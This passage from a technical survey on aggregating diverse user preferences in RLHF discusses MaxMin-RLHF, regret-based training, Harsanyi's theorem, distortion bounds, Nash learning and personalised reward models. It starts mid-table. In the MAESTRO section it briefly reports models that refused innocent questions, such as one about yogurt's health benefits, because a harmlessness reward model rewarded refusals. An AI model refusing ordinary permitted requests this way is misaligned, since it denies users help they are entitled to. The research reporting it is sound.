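| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
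| One reward model, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

At 10:1, ordinary training scored below 50 per cent with all three minorities, which means they liked the new chatbot less than the one they had before. MaxMin-RLHF scored 10 to 15 points higher with them, with no visible drop for the majority.

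That comparison makes the method look better than it should. The researchers describe learning the clusters from an even mix of the two groups, with 30 users from each, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward model trained at 1:1. There, the minority's gain shrinks to 8, 2 and 3 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so one answer is worth about two points. The researchers also did not train a chatbot on the average of the separate reward models, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the minimum rule and how much from modelling the groups separately.

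### The case for the worst-off

Chakraborty and colleagues take their rule from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, which also sets out the refinement now called leximin. The best-known argument for such a rule is in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. He argued that they would guard against the worst position because they would have no basis for estimating their chances, they could secure an acceptable minimum, and other principles might lead to intolerable outcomes.

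The argument applies only partly to chatbots. Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions and with goods such as rights, income and opportunities. He wrote in 1974 that he did not intend the rule for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. A developer can also count the users in each group, so the chances of belonging to each one can be known. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a similar choice, made without knowing one's own position, but gave everyone an equal chance of each position and arrived at the average rule. An answer in an unwelcome style is also tolerable. The argument has more force for the financial-aid chatbot, because low-income students have much more at stake.

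The opposite worry, that the average rule will write off a small group, has a precise form in Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. Their lemma compares two policies. One treats everybody reasonably well, and the other gives most people $\Delta$ points more and the remaining share $q$ of people $\Delta$ points less. Switching to the second policy changes the average by $(1-2q)\Delta$, so the average rule favours it whenever $q$ is below one half. The minimum rule rejects it, since the worst score falls by $\Delta$. (In the paper, the "people" are different weightings of objectives such as harmlessness and helpfulness, but the arithmetic is the same for groups of users.)

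The threshold of one half depends on the assumption that gains and losses are equal. If the winners gain $a$ points each and the losers lose $b$, the average rises when

$$q < \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

In the financial-aid example, $a = 1$ and $b = 20$, which gives the threshold of about 5 per cent. The average rule thus protects small groups with a lot at stake, but it does not protect a group of 49 per cent if the others have slightly more to gain than the group has to lose.

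### Six points for one

The minimum rule has no such threshold, so it can cause a large total loss for a small gain to the worst-off group. Suppose a majority of 90 per cent scores answer P at 9 and answer Q at 3, and a minority of 10 per cent scores P at 2 and Q at 3. The minimum rule picks Q, because its lowest score is 3 and P's is 2. Compared with P, each member of the majority loses 6 points and each member of the minority gains 1. Among 100 users, that is 540 points lost and 10 gained. Leximin also picks Q, since it differs from the minimum rule only when the lowest scores are equal. The average and product rules both pick P.

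One reply is to measure each group's regret, which is the difference between the score of its best option and the score of the option it gets. The majority's best option is P, with a score of 9, and the minority's is Q, with a score of 3.

| Choice | Majority's regret | Minority's regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Q | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Always P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P six times in seven, otherwise Q | 6/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 |

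If the system must always give the same answer, minimising the largest regret selects P. A chatbot can vary its answers, and if it gives P with probability $p$, the majority's average regret is $6(1-p)$ and the minority's is $p$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 6/7$. Even when answers can vary, the minimum rule never gives P, because any use of P lowers the minority's average score below 3.

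The regret rule does not always favour the majority. Suppose there is a third answer, R, which the minority scores at 10 and the majority at 0. The minority's regret for P jumps from 1 to 8, although nobody has changed their mind about P. The largest regret is now smallest when the system gives P nine times in 17 and R eight times in 17, so the minority, 10 per cent of users, gets its favourite answer almost half the time. Like the minimum rule, the regret rule takes no account of group size. Its result also depends on which options the designer considers available.

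Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, built a training method on this idea. They also use expectation-maximisation, but each annotator belongs partly to every group, in proportion to how well the group explains that person's choices. For each group $k$ they train a policy $\pi_k$ directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The regret of a shared policy $\pi$ is then

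$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k].$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, so $\lambda \log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{base}})$ equals the group's reward $r_k$, apart from a constant for each prompt. That constant cancels in the subtraction, so regret avoids the zero-point problem of MaxMin-RLHF. Regret still needs a common unit, because a group that chooses more consistently gets more widely spaced scores and therefore larger regrets.

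To find the shared policy, the algorithm first trains on everyone's comparisons with each group weighted equally. It then measures each group's regret, gives more weight to the groups with large regrets and trains again. A version that needs less computation reuses the groups' existing policies and only decides how often to use each one. Chidambaram and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the mixture and an opponent picks the group with the most regret. For P and Q, the solution is the six-to-one mixture.

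They tested the main method on Mistral 7B, with simulated users whose answers followed either opinion surveys from four countries or invented personality profiles. Each figure below is the largest regret among the groups.

| Method | Opinion surveys | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One policy trained on everyone | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Group policies used equally often | 3.54 | 6.26 |

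The worst regret fell by almost half on the surveys and by about a sixth on the personalities. In the survey data, Mexico, with 30 per cent of the users, was the worst-served group, while Britain, with 15 per cent, had no regret, so the group that needs help is not always the smallest. The researchers did not compare their method with MaxMin-RLHF. They measured regret for the groups that their own clustering had found, so a mistake in the clustering would also distort the results.

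### Who draws the groups

The outcome of both methods can depend on how users are divided into groups. Suppose 100 users score P and Q as above, except that the ten in the minority disagree about Q. All ten score P at 2, but nine score Q at 3⅓ and one scores it at 0, so their average for Q is still 3.

| Groups | Lowest average for P | Lowest average for Q | Minimum rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
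| All 100 together | 8.3 | 3 | P |
| 90 and 10 | 2 | 3 | Q |
| 90, 9 and 1 | 2 | 0 | P |

Each user's scores are the same in every row. Splitting a group can never raise an option's lowest group average. With a single group, the minimum rule is the same as the average rule, and with one group per user, it maximizes the score of the least happy user. The number of groups therefore determines how far the method moves from the average rule towards maximizing the lowest individual score.

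The average rule avoids this problem only if groups count in proportion to their size. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treat each country in an international opinion survey as one group and count every country once when they average, so dividing a country in two would double its influence. They also train with the minimum and maximum rules, and warn that the maximum may neglect underrepresented groups.

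Grouping people by country is convenient, but it hides minorities within each country. In the survey data that Chidambaram and colleagues used, 84 per cent of Mexican respondents supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13 per cent opposed it. A rule based only on each country's overall score doesn't account for how well that 13 per cent is served.

Clustering people by their choices avoids fixing the groups in advance, but researchers still have to choose how many to use. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four for both datasets because one measure of quality improved little with more groups, while accuracy showed no trend. Four matches the number of countries in the survey dataset, but the other dataset had only three personalities, which they had created themselves. They acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum and that the clusters can depend on the starting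 point.

The data may not reveal the groups. Suppose half the users want the opposite of what the other half want, and each user compares only one pair of answers. Every pair then splits fifty-fifty, as it would if everybody were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that even infinitely many users would not be enough to tell these cases apart, but that asking each user to pick the best of three answers can be, under mild conditions. For example, if half the users want long answers and half want short ones, hardly anyone picks an answer of medium length over a short and a long one, whereas indifferent users pick it a third of the time. In an experiment with two exactly opposite personalities, moving from two options to three raised accuracy from 52 to 58 per cent for one and from 55 to 58 per cent for the other.

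### When a handful of users steers the training

Because the minimum rule ignores group size, a cluster of five users can determine the training for everyone. If those users are hard to please, they will do so permanently. Suppose they score every answer between 1 and 1.5, while everyone else's scores range from 3 to 9. MaxMin-RLHF then trains only to raise the five users' scores, which can improve by at most half a point. Under the regret rule they matter much less, because they can never lose more than half a point.

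A small cluster may also appear to be the worst off by mistake, because a reward model fitted to few comparisons is unreliable. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the film-review experiment and found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to parity between the groups only once the minority reached about 20 per cent of the annotators. In a variant where the minority wanted reviews both positive and concise, the minority's average score was 0.67 when it made up 20 per cent of the annotators and 0.59 when it made up 1 per cent. A policy trained on the true scores reached 0.81. MaxMin-RLHF thus served the minority worst when it was smallest, which is also when, according to the theorem, ordinary RLHF neglects it most.

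A softer version of the rule gives every group some weight. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) keeps a running average of how well the policy has matched each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives more weight to groups that lag behind. With two groups at 0.9 and 0.7, the lower one gets about 88 per cent of the weight. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method returns to a plain average. On survey questions, with groups defined by country or demographic category, it improved the worst group's score by up to 28 per cent over the average rule, and its overall score was higher than the minimum rule's in most tests. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and their task was to predict how a group would answer a survey, which is a different task from chatting with its members.

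### An adversary that looks for neglected preferences

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains one model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and does not use separate groups. The weights can take any value from one extreme to the other, so the developer has to choose which ones to train on. A fixed choice may leave the model undertrained on some weights, and it is hard to know in advance which.

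MAESTRO therefore lets an adversary control a probability distribution over the possible weights. Before each model update, the adversary shifts the distribution towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst, and the model then trains on weights drawn from it. Lee and colleagues use a distribution because the single worst weighting can change abruptly from one step to the next, and training on it alone would improve the model only at that point. Using a spread of difficult weights makes training steadier and prevents one extreme weighting from dominating, as a tiny group can in MaxMin-RLHF.

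The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and scored its answers with automatic reward models at 11 weightings. The results below are for BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. Bone Soups merges several separately trained models, and Panacea trains one model on a fixed distribution of weights.

| Method | Harmless–helpful: worst weighting | Harmless–helpful: average | Humorous–helpful: worst weighting | Humorous–helpful: average |
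|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

MAESTRO improved both the worst case and the average because the model has each user's weights and can adjust its answers to them, so helping one user doesn't require giving everyone else a worse answer. In the example with P and Q, such a model would give the majority P and the minority Q.

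These methods differ in more than their choice of weights, so it is more informative to compare MAESTRO with versions of itself trained on three fixed distributions of weights. The distribution concentrated on balanced weights did best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness. Training with the adversary matched or beat all three on both pairs, though its lead on the first was modest. On a summarisation task, where the two objectives barely conflict, Bone Soups did better than MAESTRO at the worst weighting.

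The adversary depends on accurate scores. On another dataset, models told to put most weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the harmlessness reward model scored refusals highly. This happened with every method the researchers tested, and they detected the mistake only by using a second set of reward models that they had kept out of training.

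## Aiming at the average when only comparisons are seen

MaxMin-RLHF aims to raise the score of the worst-off group. Much of the theoretical work on learning from comparisons aims at the highest average score instead. The best-known argument for the average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites this theorem to justify aiming at the average.

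### Harsanyi's theorem and its critics

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes with known probabilities. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The group's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility too.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is also indifferent.

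The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, which mathematicians call an affine combination. If the group must also prefer whatever some members prefer and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive. Treating everyone alike makes the weights equal, which gives the average rule.

Other rules, such as the product rule, which multiplies the users' scores, break the premises. Suppose answer X gives Ann 9 points and Ben 1, answer Y gives Ann 1 and Ben 9, and answer Z gives each of them 5. A coin toss between X and Y also gives each an expected 5 points, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. Under the average rule, X, Y, Z and the toss all score 5, which satisfies the premises. Under the product rule, X and Y score 9 and Z scores 25. If the toss scores 9, because both of its outcomes do, it ranks below Z although Ann and Ben are indifferent,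 which violates the third premise. If the toss's score is the product of their expected points, it scores 25, more than either outcome, which violates the second.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second premise is wrong for groups. The toss gives Ann and Ben an equal chance, so it seems fairer than choosing X, but the premise makes the group indifferent between the two. The objection applies to chatbots because they can vary their answers. MaxMin-RLHF ranks the toss above X because it takes the minimum of the groups' average rewards.

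Another objection is that a person's choices among lotteries don't fix the unit of their utility, so equal weights mean nothing until someone decides how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Ben's. Sen added that the numbers representing a person's choices among lotteries need not measure how well off that person is.

The average also doesn't depend on how the points are distributed among users. Its defenders reply that utilities already reflect how much each gain or loss matters to the person, so extra weight for equality would count the same thing twice. This reply depends on how accurate the utilities are, and a reward model's scores are a rough substitute for them.

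### Only the average survives a missing zero point

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, arrive at the same formula from the limits of the data. Comparisons leave the zero point of each user's scores unknown. Suppose one type of user scores answers V and W at 5 and 2, and another type scores them at 1 and 3. Adding 5 points to both of the second type's scores would not change any of that type's choices, but it would change the result of two rules:

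| Rule | Original scores | After adding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | V (3 against 2.5) | V (5.5 against 5) |
| Product | W (6 against 5) | V (30 against 16) |
| Minimum | W (2 against 1) | V (5 against 2) |

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only an affine combination ranks the answers the same way for every set of scores that fits the choices. This rules out the minimum and product rules as targets. The theorem covers rules that rate an answer by the users' scores for that answer alone, so it doesn't apply to the Borda count, which also depends on the other answers. Among affine combinations, Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

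The theorem is about what can be learned from comparisons, not about which rule is fair. A developer who can fix the zero point in another way, for example with an option that every user is known to score at 0, can still use the minimum or the product. The theorem also assumes that everyone's choices follow the same curve. This sets a common unit for all users, so a user who chooses more consistently counts as having stronger preferences. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

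### What mistakes reveal

Even if the average is the right target, comparisons may not show which answer has the highest one. Suppose 60 per cent of users value answer A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.36. How often A wins depends on the choice sharpness η:

| η | Majority picks A | Minority picks A | A wins overall |
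|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

With η = 10, A wins 44 per cent of comparisons, so a method that picks the more frequent winner chooses B, which is correct. With η = 50, A wins 60 per cent, so the same method wrongly chooses A. Its choice changes at about η = 16.

The users' errors can show how strong their preferences are. With η = 10, members of the majority pick the answer they like less 27 per cent of the time because their preference is mild, while members of the minority almost never do because theirs is strong. With η = 50, hardly anyone makes a mistake, so a preference of 0.1 points looks the same as a preference of 1 point.

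For small differences the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, and A's win rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{4}\left(\bar u(A) - \bar u(B)\right),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average score. If the curve were straight everywhere, win rates would always rank two answers by their averages. But it flattens as the difference grows, so each extra point of preference has less effect on the win rate.

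Knowing η does not solve the problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) constructs a population in which the comparisons contain no useful information. In a version with η = 10, one answer among many is special. A minority of 4.8 per cent scores it at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else scores it at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's slight one cancel out, so every pair splits fifty-fifty. The special answer's average is about 0.048, five times that of any other, but the data would look the same whichever answer were special. A method that uses one comparison per user can therefore only guess. The average rule would choose the small minority's answer here, but the developer cannot calculate the averages from these comparisons.

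Ordinary RLHF, which ranks answers by their Borda scores, can also miss the best average in less extreme cases. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user:

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

With η = 1, the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so it has the highest Borda score even though its average score is the lowest. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. The win rates would be the same if all users were alike and slightly preferred the medium summary, so the mistake can't be detected from the comparisons alone. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average score from comparisons that don't record who made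 them. The medium summary is the right choice under the minimum rule, however, because it is the only one that no type scores at 0.

The Borda ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares most often, whereas the average does not. Shirali and colleagues tested this effect on 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, using scores they had estimated for each political group. Comparing some options more often than others could change the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions and the top option in 136.

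### How much of the average a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure these losses with a quantity called distortion. Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1 and the number of comparisons grows without limit. The distortion of a method $f$ is

$$\operatorname{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_x \bar u(x)}{\bar u(f)},$$

where $\bar u(f)$ is the average score of the answers that the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half the average they could have had. If training must keep the policy close to the starting model, the numerator becomes the best average of any policy that stays equally close.

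They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The formula compares two slopes. At η = 10, a very small preference moves the win rate by 2.5 for each point of difference, while a full-point preference moves it by only 0.5. A point of mild preference can therefore count five times as much as a point of strong preference.

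Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on a game between two policies, achieves this best possible value. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF's distortion is at least about η for large η and at most the square of the best possible value.

| η | Best possible distortion | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
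| 50 | 25 | 625 |

At a value of 4.6, users pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1 per cent of the time. Gölz and colleagues consider a worst-case loss of 2.34 quite reasonable. In their model, the results for RLHF also hold for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

RLHF can do much worse when training must keep the policy near its starting point. Suppose η = 10 and there are three answers. Almost all users score answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in a thousand scores B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The starting policy almost never gives C, and training can't make C much more likely, so the choice is effectively between A and B. A's average score is 0.1, about 100 times B's.

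But suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C. A and B both lose to C almost every time, but B wins slightly more often, 0.10 per cent of the time against 0.06 for A, because its few supporters reliably choose it over C. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and training moves the policy towards B, even though only one user in a thousand prefers B to A.

Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the developer picks the two answers in a pair together, instead of drawing each independently, the distortion can be unlimited at any η.

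In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues greatly weaken this criticism. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the starting model gives. If the two match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to η, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. If they don't match, the distortion in a typical range of KL penalties grows roughly as η times the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions of answers. They conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down. Developers can avoid the problem by drawing the compared answers from the starting model, but may still face it if they reuse an older dataset.

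### Cycles, lotteries and a game between two policies

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it must rank the answers from best to worst even if the majority's preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example of the Schulze method, X beat Y by seven votes to two, Y beat Z by six to three, and Z beat X by five to four. If a system always gave any one of these answers, most people would prefer one of the other two.

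A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing at random with carefully set probabilities. Let $M(x, y)$ be the share of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every answer $y$,

$$\sum_x p(x)\, M(x, y) \ge 0.$$

In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin in the contest between the other two. The margins are 5 votes for X over Y, 3 for Y over Z, and 1 for Z over X. The lottery therefore picks X with probability 3/9, Y with probability 1/9, and Z with probability 5/9.

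Against an opponent that always gives X, the lottery wins by 1 vote when it picks Z and loses by 5 when it picks Y. It picks Z five times as often as Y, so the gains and losses cancel out. The same happens against an opponent that always gives Y or always gives Z, so no other way of answering beats the lottery on average.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and others proposed, applies this idea to whole policies. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces an answer to the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is the share of people who prefer the first answer. Training looks for the policy with the best worst-case payoff:

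$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Since both players have the same options, the solution wins at least half the time against any rival. A language model has too many possible answers for the game to be solved exactly, so it trains against opponents built from its own successive versions. A KL penalty on both players keeps them near the starting model.

The guarantee on the average holds because the chosen policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the best average. If its average were lower than that rival's by more than the factor in the formula above, it would lose to that rival more than half the time. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning would compare A and B directly, and A would win 73 per cent of the time.

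This protects the average in the worst case but gives no special protection to minorities. If one answer beats every other by even a small majority, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. With η = 50, Nash learning would give answer A to everyone in the 60–40 example, although B's average is almost twice as high. It improves on the Borda count because exact copies of an answer do not affect the result, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can.

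### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the reward model but change how it learns. They first show that RLHF with the usual loss learns a weighted average of the users' preferences when scores are linear in an answer's features and the differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. Each user's weight is the typical variance of their choices. For a single pair, this variance is 0.25 if the user picks each answer half the time, but only about 0.01 if the user picks the same answer 99 per cent of the time. Users with strong preferences therefore count for less than they should.

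Their remedy, the sign estimator, counts only whether the reward model predicts the right winner and ignores how confident the prediction is. Training fits the scores to agree with as many individual comparisons as possible.

This recovers the average's ranking if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. More than half the people then choose the answer with the higher average in every pair. The 60–40 example is not symmetric, because the majority's preference for A over B is 0.44 points above the average and the minority's is 0.66 points below it. With η = 50, the sign estimator would therefore also pick A.

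Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini the survey answers of real Americans and asked, for 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, how likely each person was to prefer one to the other. From these probabilities they estimated each person's preferences and the true average, without requiring tastes to be symmetric. They then trained reward models on individual choices drawn from the simulation.

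| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | about 12% | about 8% |

The angle is between the learned feature weights and the true average weights, so 0° would be perfect. The sign estimator also did better than MaxMin-RLHF's clustering method with two, three or five clusters, even though the sign estimator didn't use information about who made which choice. These are useful gains for a change in the loss function alone. But the people were simulated, and the researchers tested reward models, not finished chatbots.

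A better estimate of the average may not help a minority. In the earlier example of ten annotators, six ranked the answers X, Z, Y and four ranked them Z, Y, X. The Borda count chose the compromise Z. An unrestricted sign estimator would choose X, because the ranking X, Z, Y contradicts the fewest comparisons. X also has the highest average score in that example, but the four annotators in the minority like it least.

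### One comparison per person or two

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies what a developer can learn by asking an unlimited number of people very few questions each. It assumes that a user's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that every user's vector of weights has the same length. It also assumes that the developer can find pairs of answers that differ in any chosen direction. In the main version, people never make mistakes.

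| Question to each person | What the developer can find |
|---|---|
| One comparison | The answer with the highest average |
| Two comparisons | The whole distribution of preferences |
| One comparison that asks about strong preference | The whole distribution of preferences |

The first row may seem to contradict the results of Gölz and colleagues and of Shirali and colleagues. The difference comes from the assumption of equal length. Let $\theta$ be a user's weights and $q$ the difference in features between the two answers, so that the user picks the first answer when $\theta \cdot q \ge 0$. If $q$ points in a random direction, then

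$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \ge 0\}\, q\right] = c\,\theta,$$

where $c$ is a positive number that depends only on how many features there are. Averaging over users gives $c$ times their average weights, even if each user answers a single question. In this model, someone with a mild preference between A and B must have a stronger one about something else, which other comparisons will show.

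Assuming equal length is a form of normalisation that makes a user who cares little about anything count as much as one who cares a great deal. The low-income students in the financial-aid example have far more at stake than other users, and this assumption could remove the information that the average rule needs to help them.

Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person is not enough for the minimum or product rule. Suppose that in one population, half the people like long answers, half like short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In a second population, half like formal answers, half like informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Every comparison splits fifty-fifty in both populations, so the developer can't tell them apart. A long answer of neutral formality has the same average score in both, but its lowest score is much worse in the first, because half the people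 there prefer short answers, while everyone in the second is indifferent.

Asking each person a second question solves this. The developer first asks them to choose between a long formal answer and a short informal one, then between a long informal answer and a short formal one. People in the first population pick the long answer both times or the short answer both times. People in the second pick one long answer and one short one.

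Ge and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough in general, even if people make Bradley-Terry errors. A single question about whether someone strongly prefers one answer also works, for almost any threshold of "strongly", if everyone applies the same one. A developer who knows the whole distribution can calculate the result of any rule, but the product rule still requires every score to be positive, and the minimum rule may depend on a type of user so rare that a real sample contains few or none.

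Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons from the same person differently, to estimate how much users disagree about how much better one answer is than another. They then use this estimate to correct DPO towards the average. The correction is approximate, but the developer only needs to record that the same person made both choices.

They also found an exact method for a developer who can ask a representative of every type about every pair. It uses only the cases in which all the representatives agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everybody picks A rather than everybody picking B are

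$$e^{\eta \sum_i (u_i(A) - u_i(B))},$$

so they depend on the sum of the preferences, which is what the average rule needs. In the 60–40 example, suppose three representatives of the majority and two of the minority judge A and B. Unanimous votes for B are more common than unanimous votes for A at any η, so the method finds the right answer. But all five pick B only 2 per cent of the time with η = 10, and about three times in ten million with η = 50. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any method of this kind that reliably finds the average must discard every case of disagreement.

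In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, this method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent, and the trained policy's from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. The researchers drew new choices from the simulated users until all three agreed, which is impossible with real people who have firm opinions. As a more practical alternative, they suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

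### What the best average still allows

A method with a distortion of 1 can still leave some users with nothing. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for nine users in ten and 0 for the tenth, while another scores 0.8 for everyone. The averages are 0.81 and 0.80, so the average rule picks the first answer. If the same users are in the minority on every prompt, they lose every time, and the rule never compensates them. Gölz and colleagues therefore call a high average necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

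Ge and colleagues consider a compromise that they call risk-adjusted welfare. It subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of the standard deviation of the users' scores from their average:

$$\bar u(x) - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sd}(x).$$

The first answer's standard deviation is 0.27 and the second's is 0, so the second answer wins for any $\alpha$ above about 0.04. This rule needs two comparisons per person, or one that asks about strong preference, because one ordinary comparison doesn't reveal the spread.

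A large $\alpha$ creates a different problem, because the standard deviation penalty also applies to scores above the average. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 for everyone and another scores 0.5 for half the users and 1 for the rest. The second has an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the rule ranks it below the first whenever $\alpha$ is above 1, even though it is better for half the users and worse for nobody.

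## Estimation errors and false reports when each user has a separate model

A developer who records which user made each comparison can fit a separate reward model for each user and apply any aggregation rule to the predicted scores, as long as the scores share a common scale. But a user may make too few comparisons for the model to predict their scores well, and a user who knows the rule may answer falsely to get a better result. The harm from each problem depends on the aggregation rule.

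### Sharing data between users

Zhong and colleagues study this set-up for "parties", which may be individuals or groups with lasting preferences of their own. A pretrained language model describes each answer $x$ by $d$ features, written $\phi(x)$. Party $i$ scores the answer by

$$u_i(x) = w_i \cdot U^{\top}\phi(x) + c.$$

All parties share the matrix $U$, which reduces the $d$ features to a much smaller number, $k$. Each party $i$ has its own $k$ weights, $w_i$. The developer chooses the constant $c$, which sets the zero point and keeps every score positive for the product rule.

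With 200 parties, 1,000 features and $k = 5$, entirely separate models would require learning 200,000 weights. The shared version has 5,000 entries in $U$ and 1,000 personal weights. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate $U$, so each party's own comparisons are needed mainly to estimate that party's five personal weights.

After fitting the models, the developer works out which other weights would also be consistent with each party's choices, and rates every policy by the least favourable ones. This pessimism keeps training away from answers that look good only because the data say little about them. Zhong and colleagues compare the result with the best policy that gives one fixed answer to each prompt. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it falls short by at most a constant times

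$$C\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(k^2 + \frac{d k^2 \log d}{n} + \log\frac{n}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of parties and $m$ is the number of comparisons from the party that supplied fewest. $C$ is larger when the comparisons tell little about the answers that the best policy would give. The middle term is the cost of learning $U$, and it shrinks as more parties join. The $k^2$ term does not, so every party still needs some comparisons of its own.

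The proof also requires that the parties, taken together, care about all $k$ condensed features to a similar degree. If only one party in 200 cares about something, the other 199 don't help the system learn it. Sharing therefore helps a minority most when it weighs familiar qualities differently, and least when it cares about a quality everyone else ignores.

In a simulation with 24 parties in three equal camps, the shared method performed better than separate models at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. A single pooled model had a large loss no matter how much data it had, even when every party counted equally.

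Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, allow the shared part to be a more general function, such as several layers of a neural network. For a new user, the system can then reuse this part and learn only a few personal weights. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, personal reward models predicted annotators' choices better than a single model did. However, they used the five annotators who had made the most comparisons, with 5,373 from each, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for people who have made only a few.

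### Do some rules need more data?

Zhong and colleagues prove the same formula for the average, product and minimum rules. They do not cover the maximum. Park and colleagues do, with the family

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\alpha u_i(x)}\right),$$

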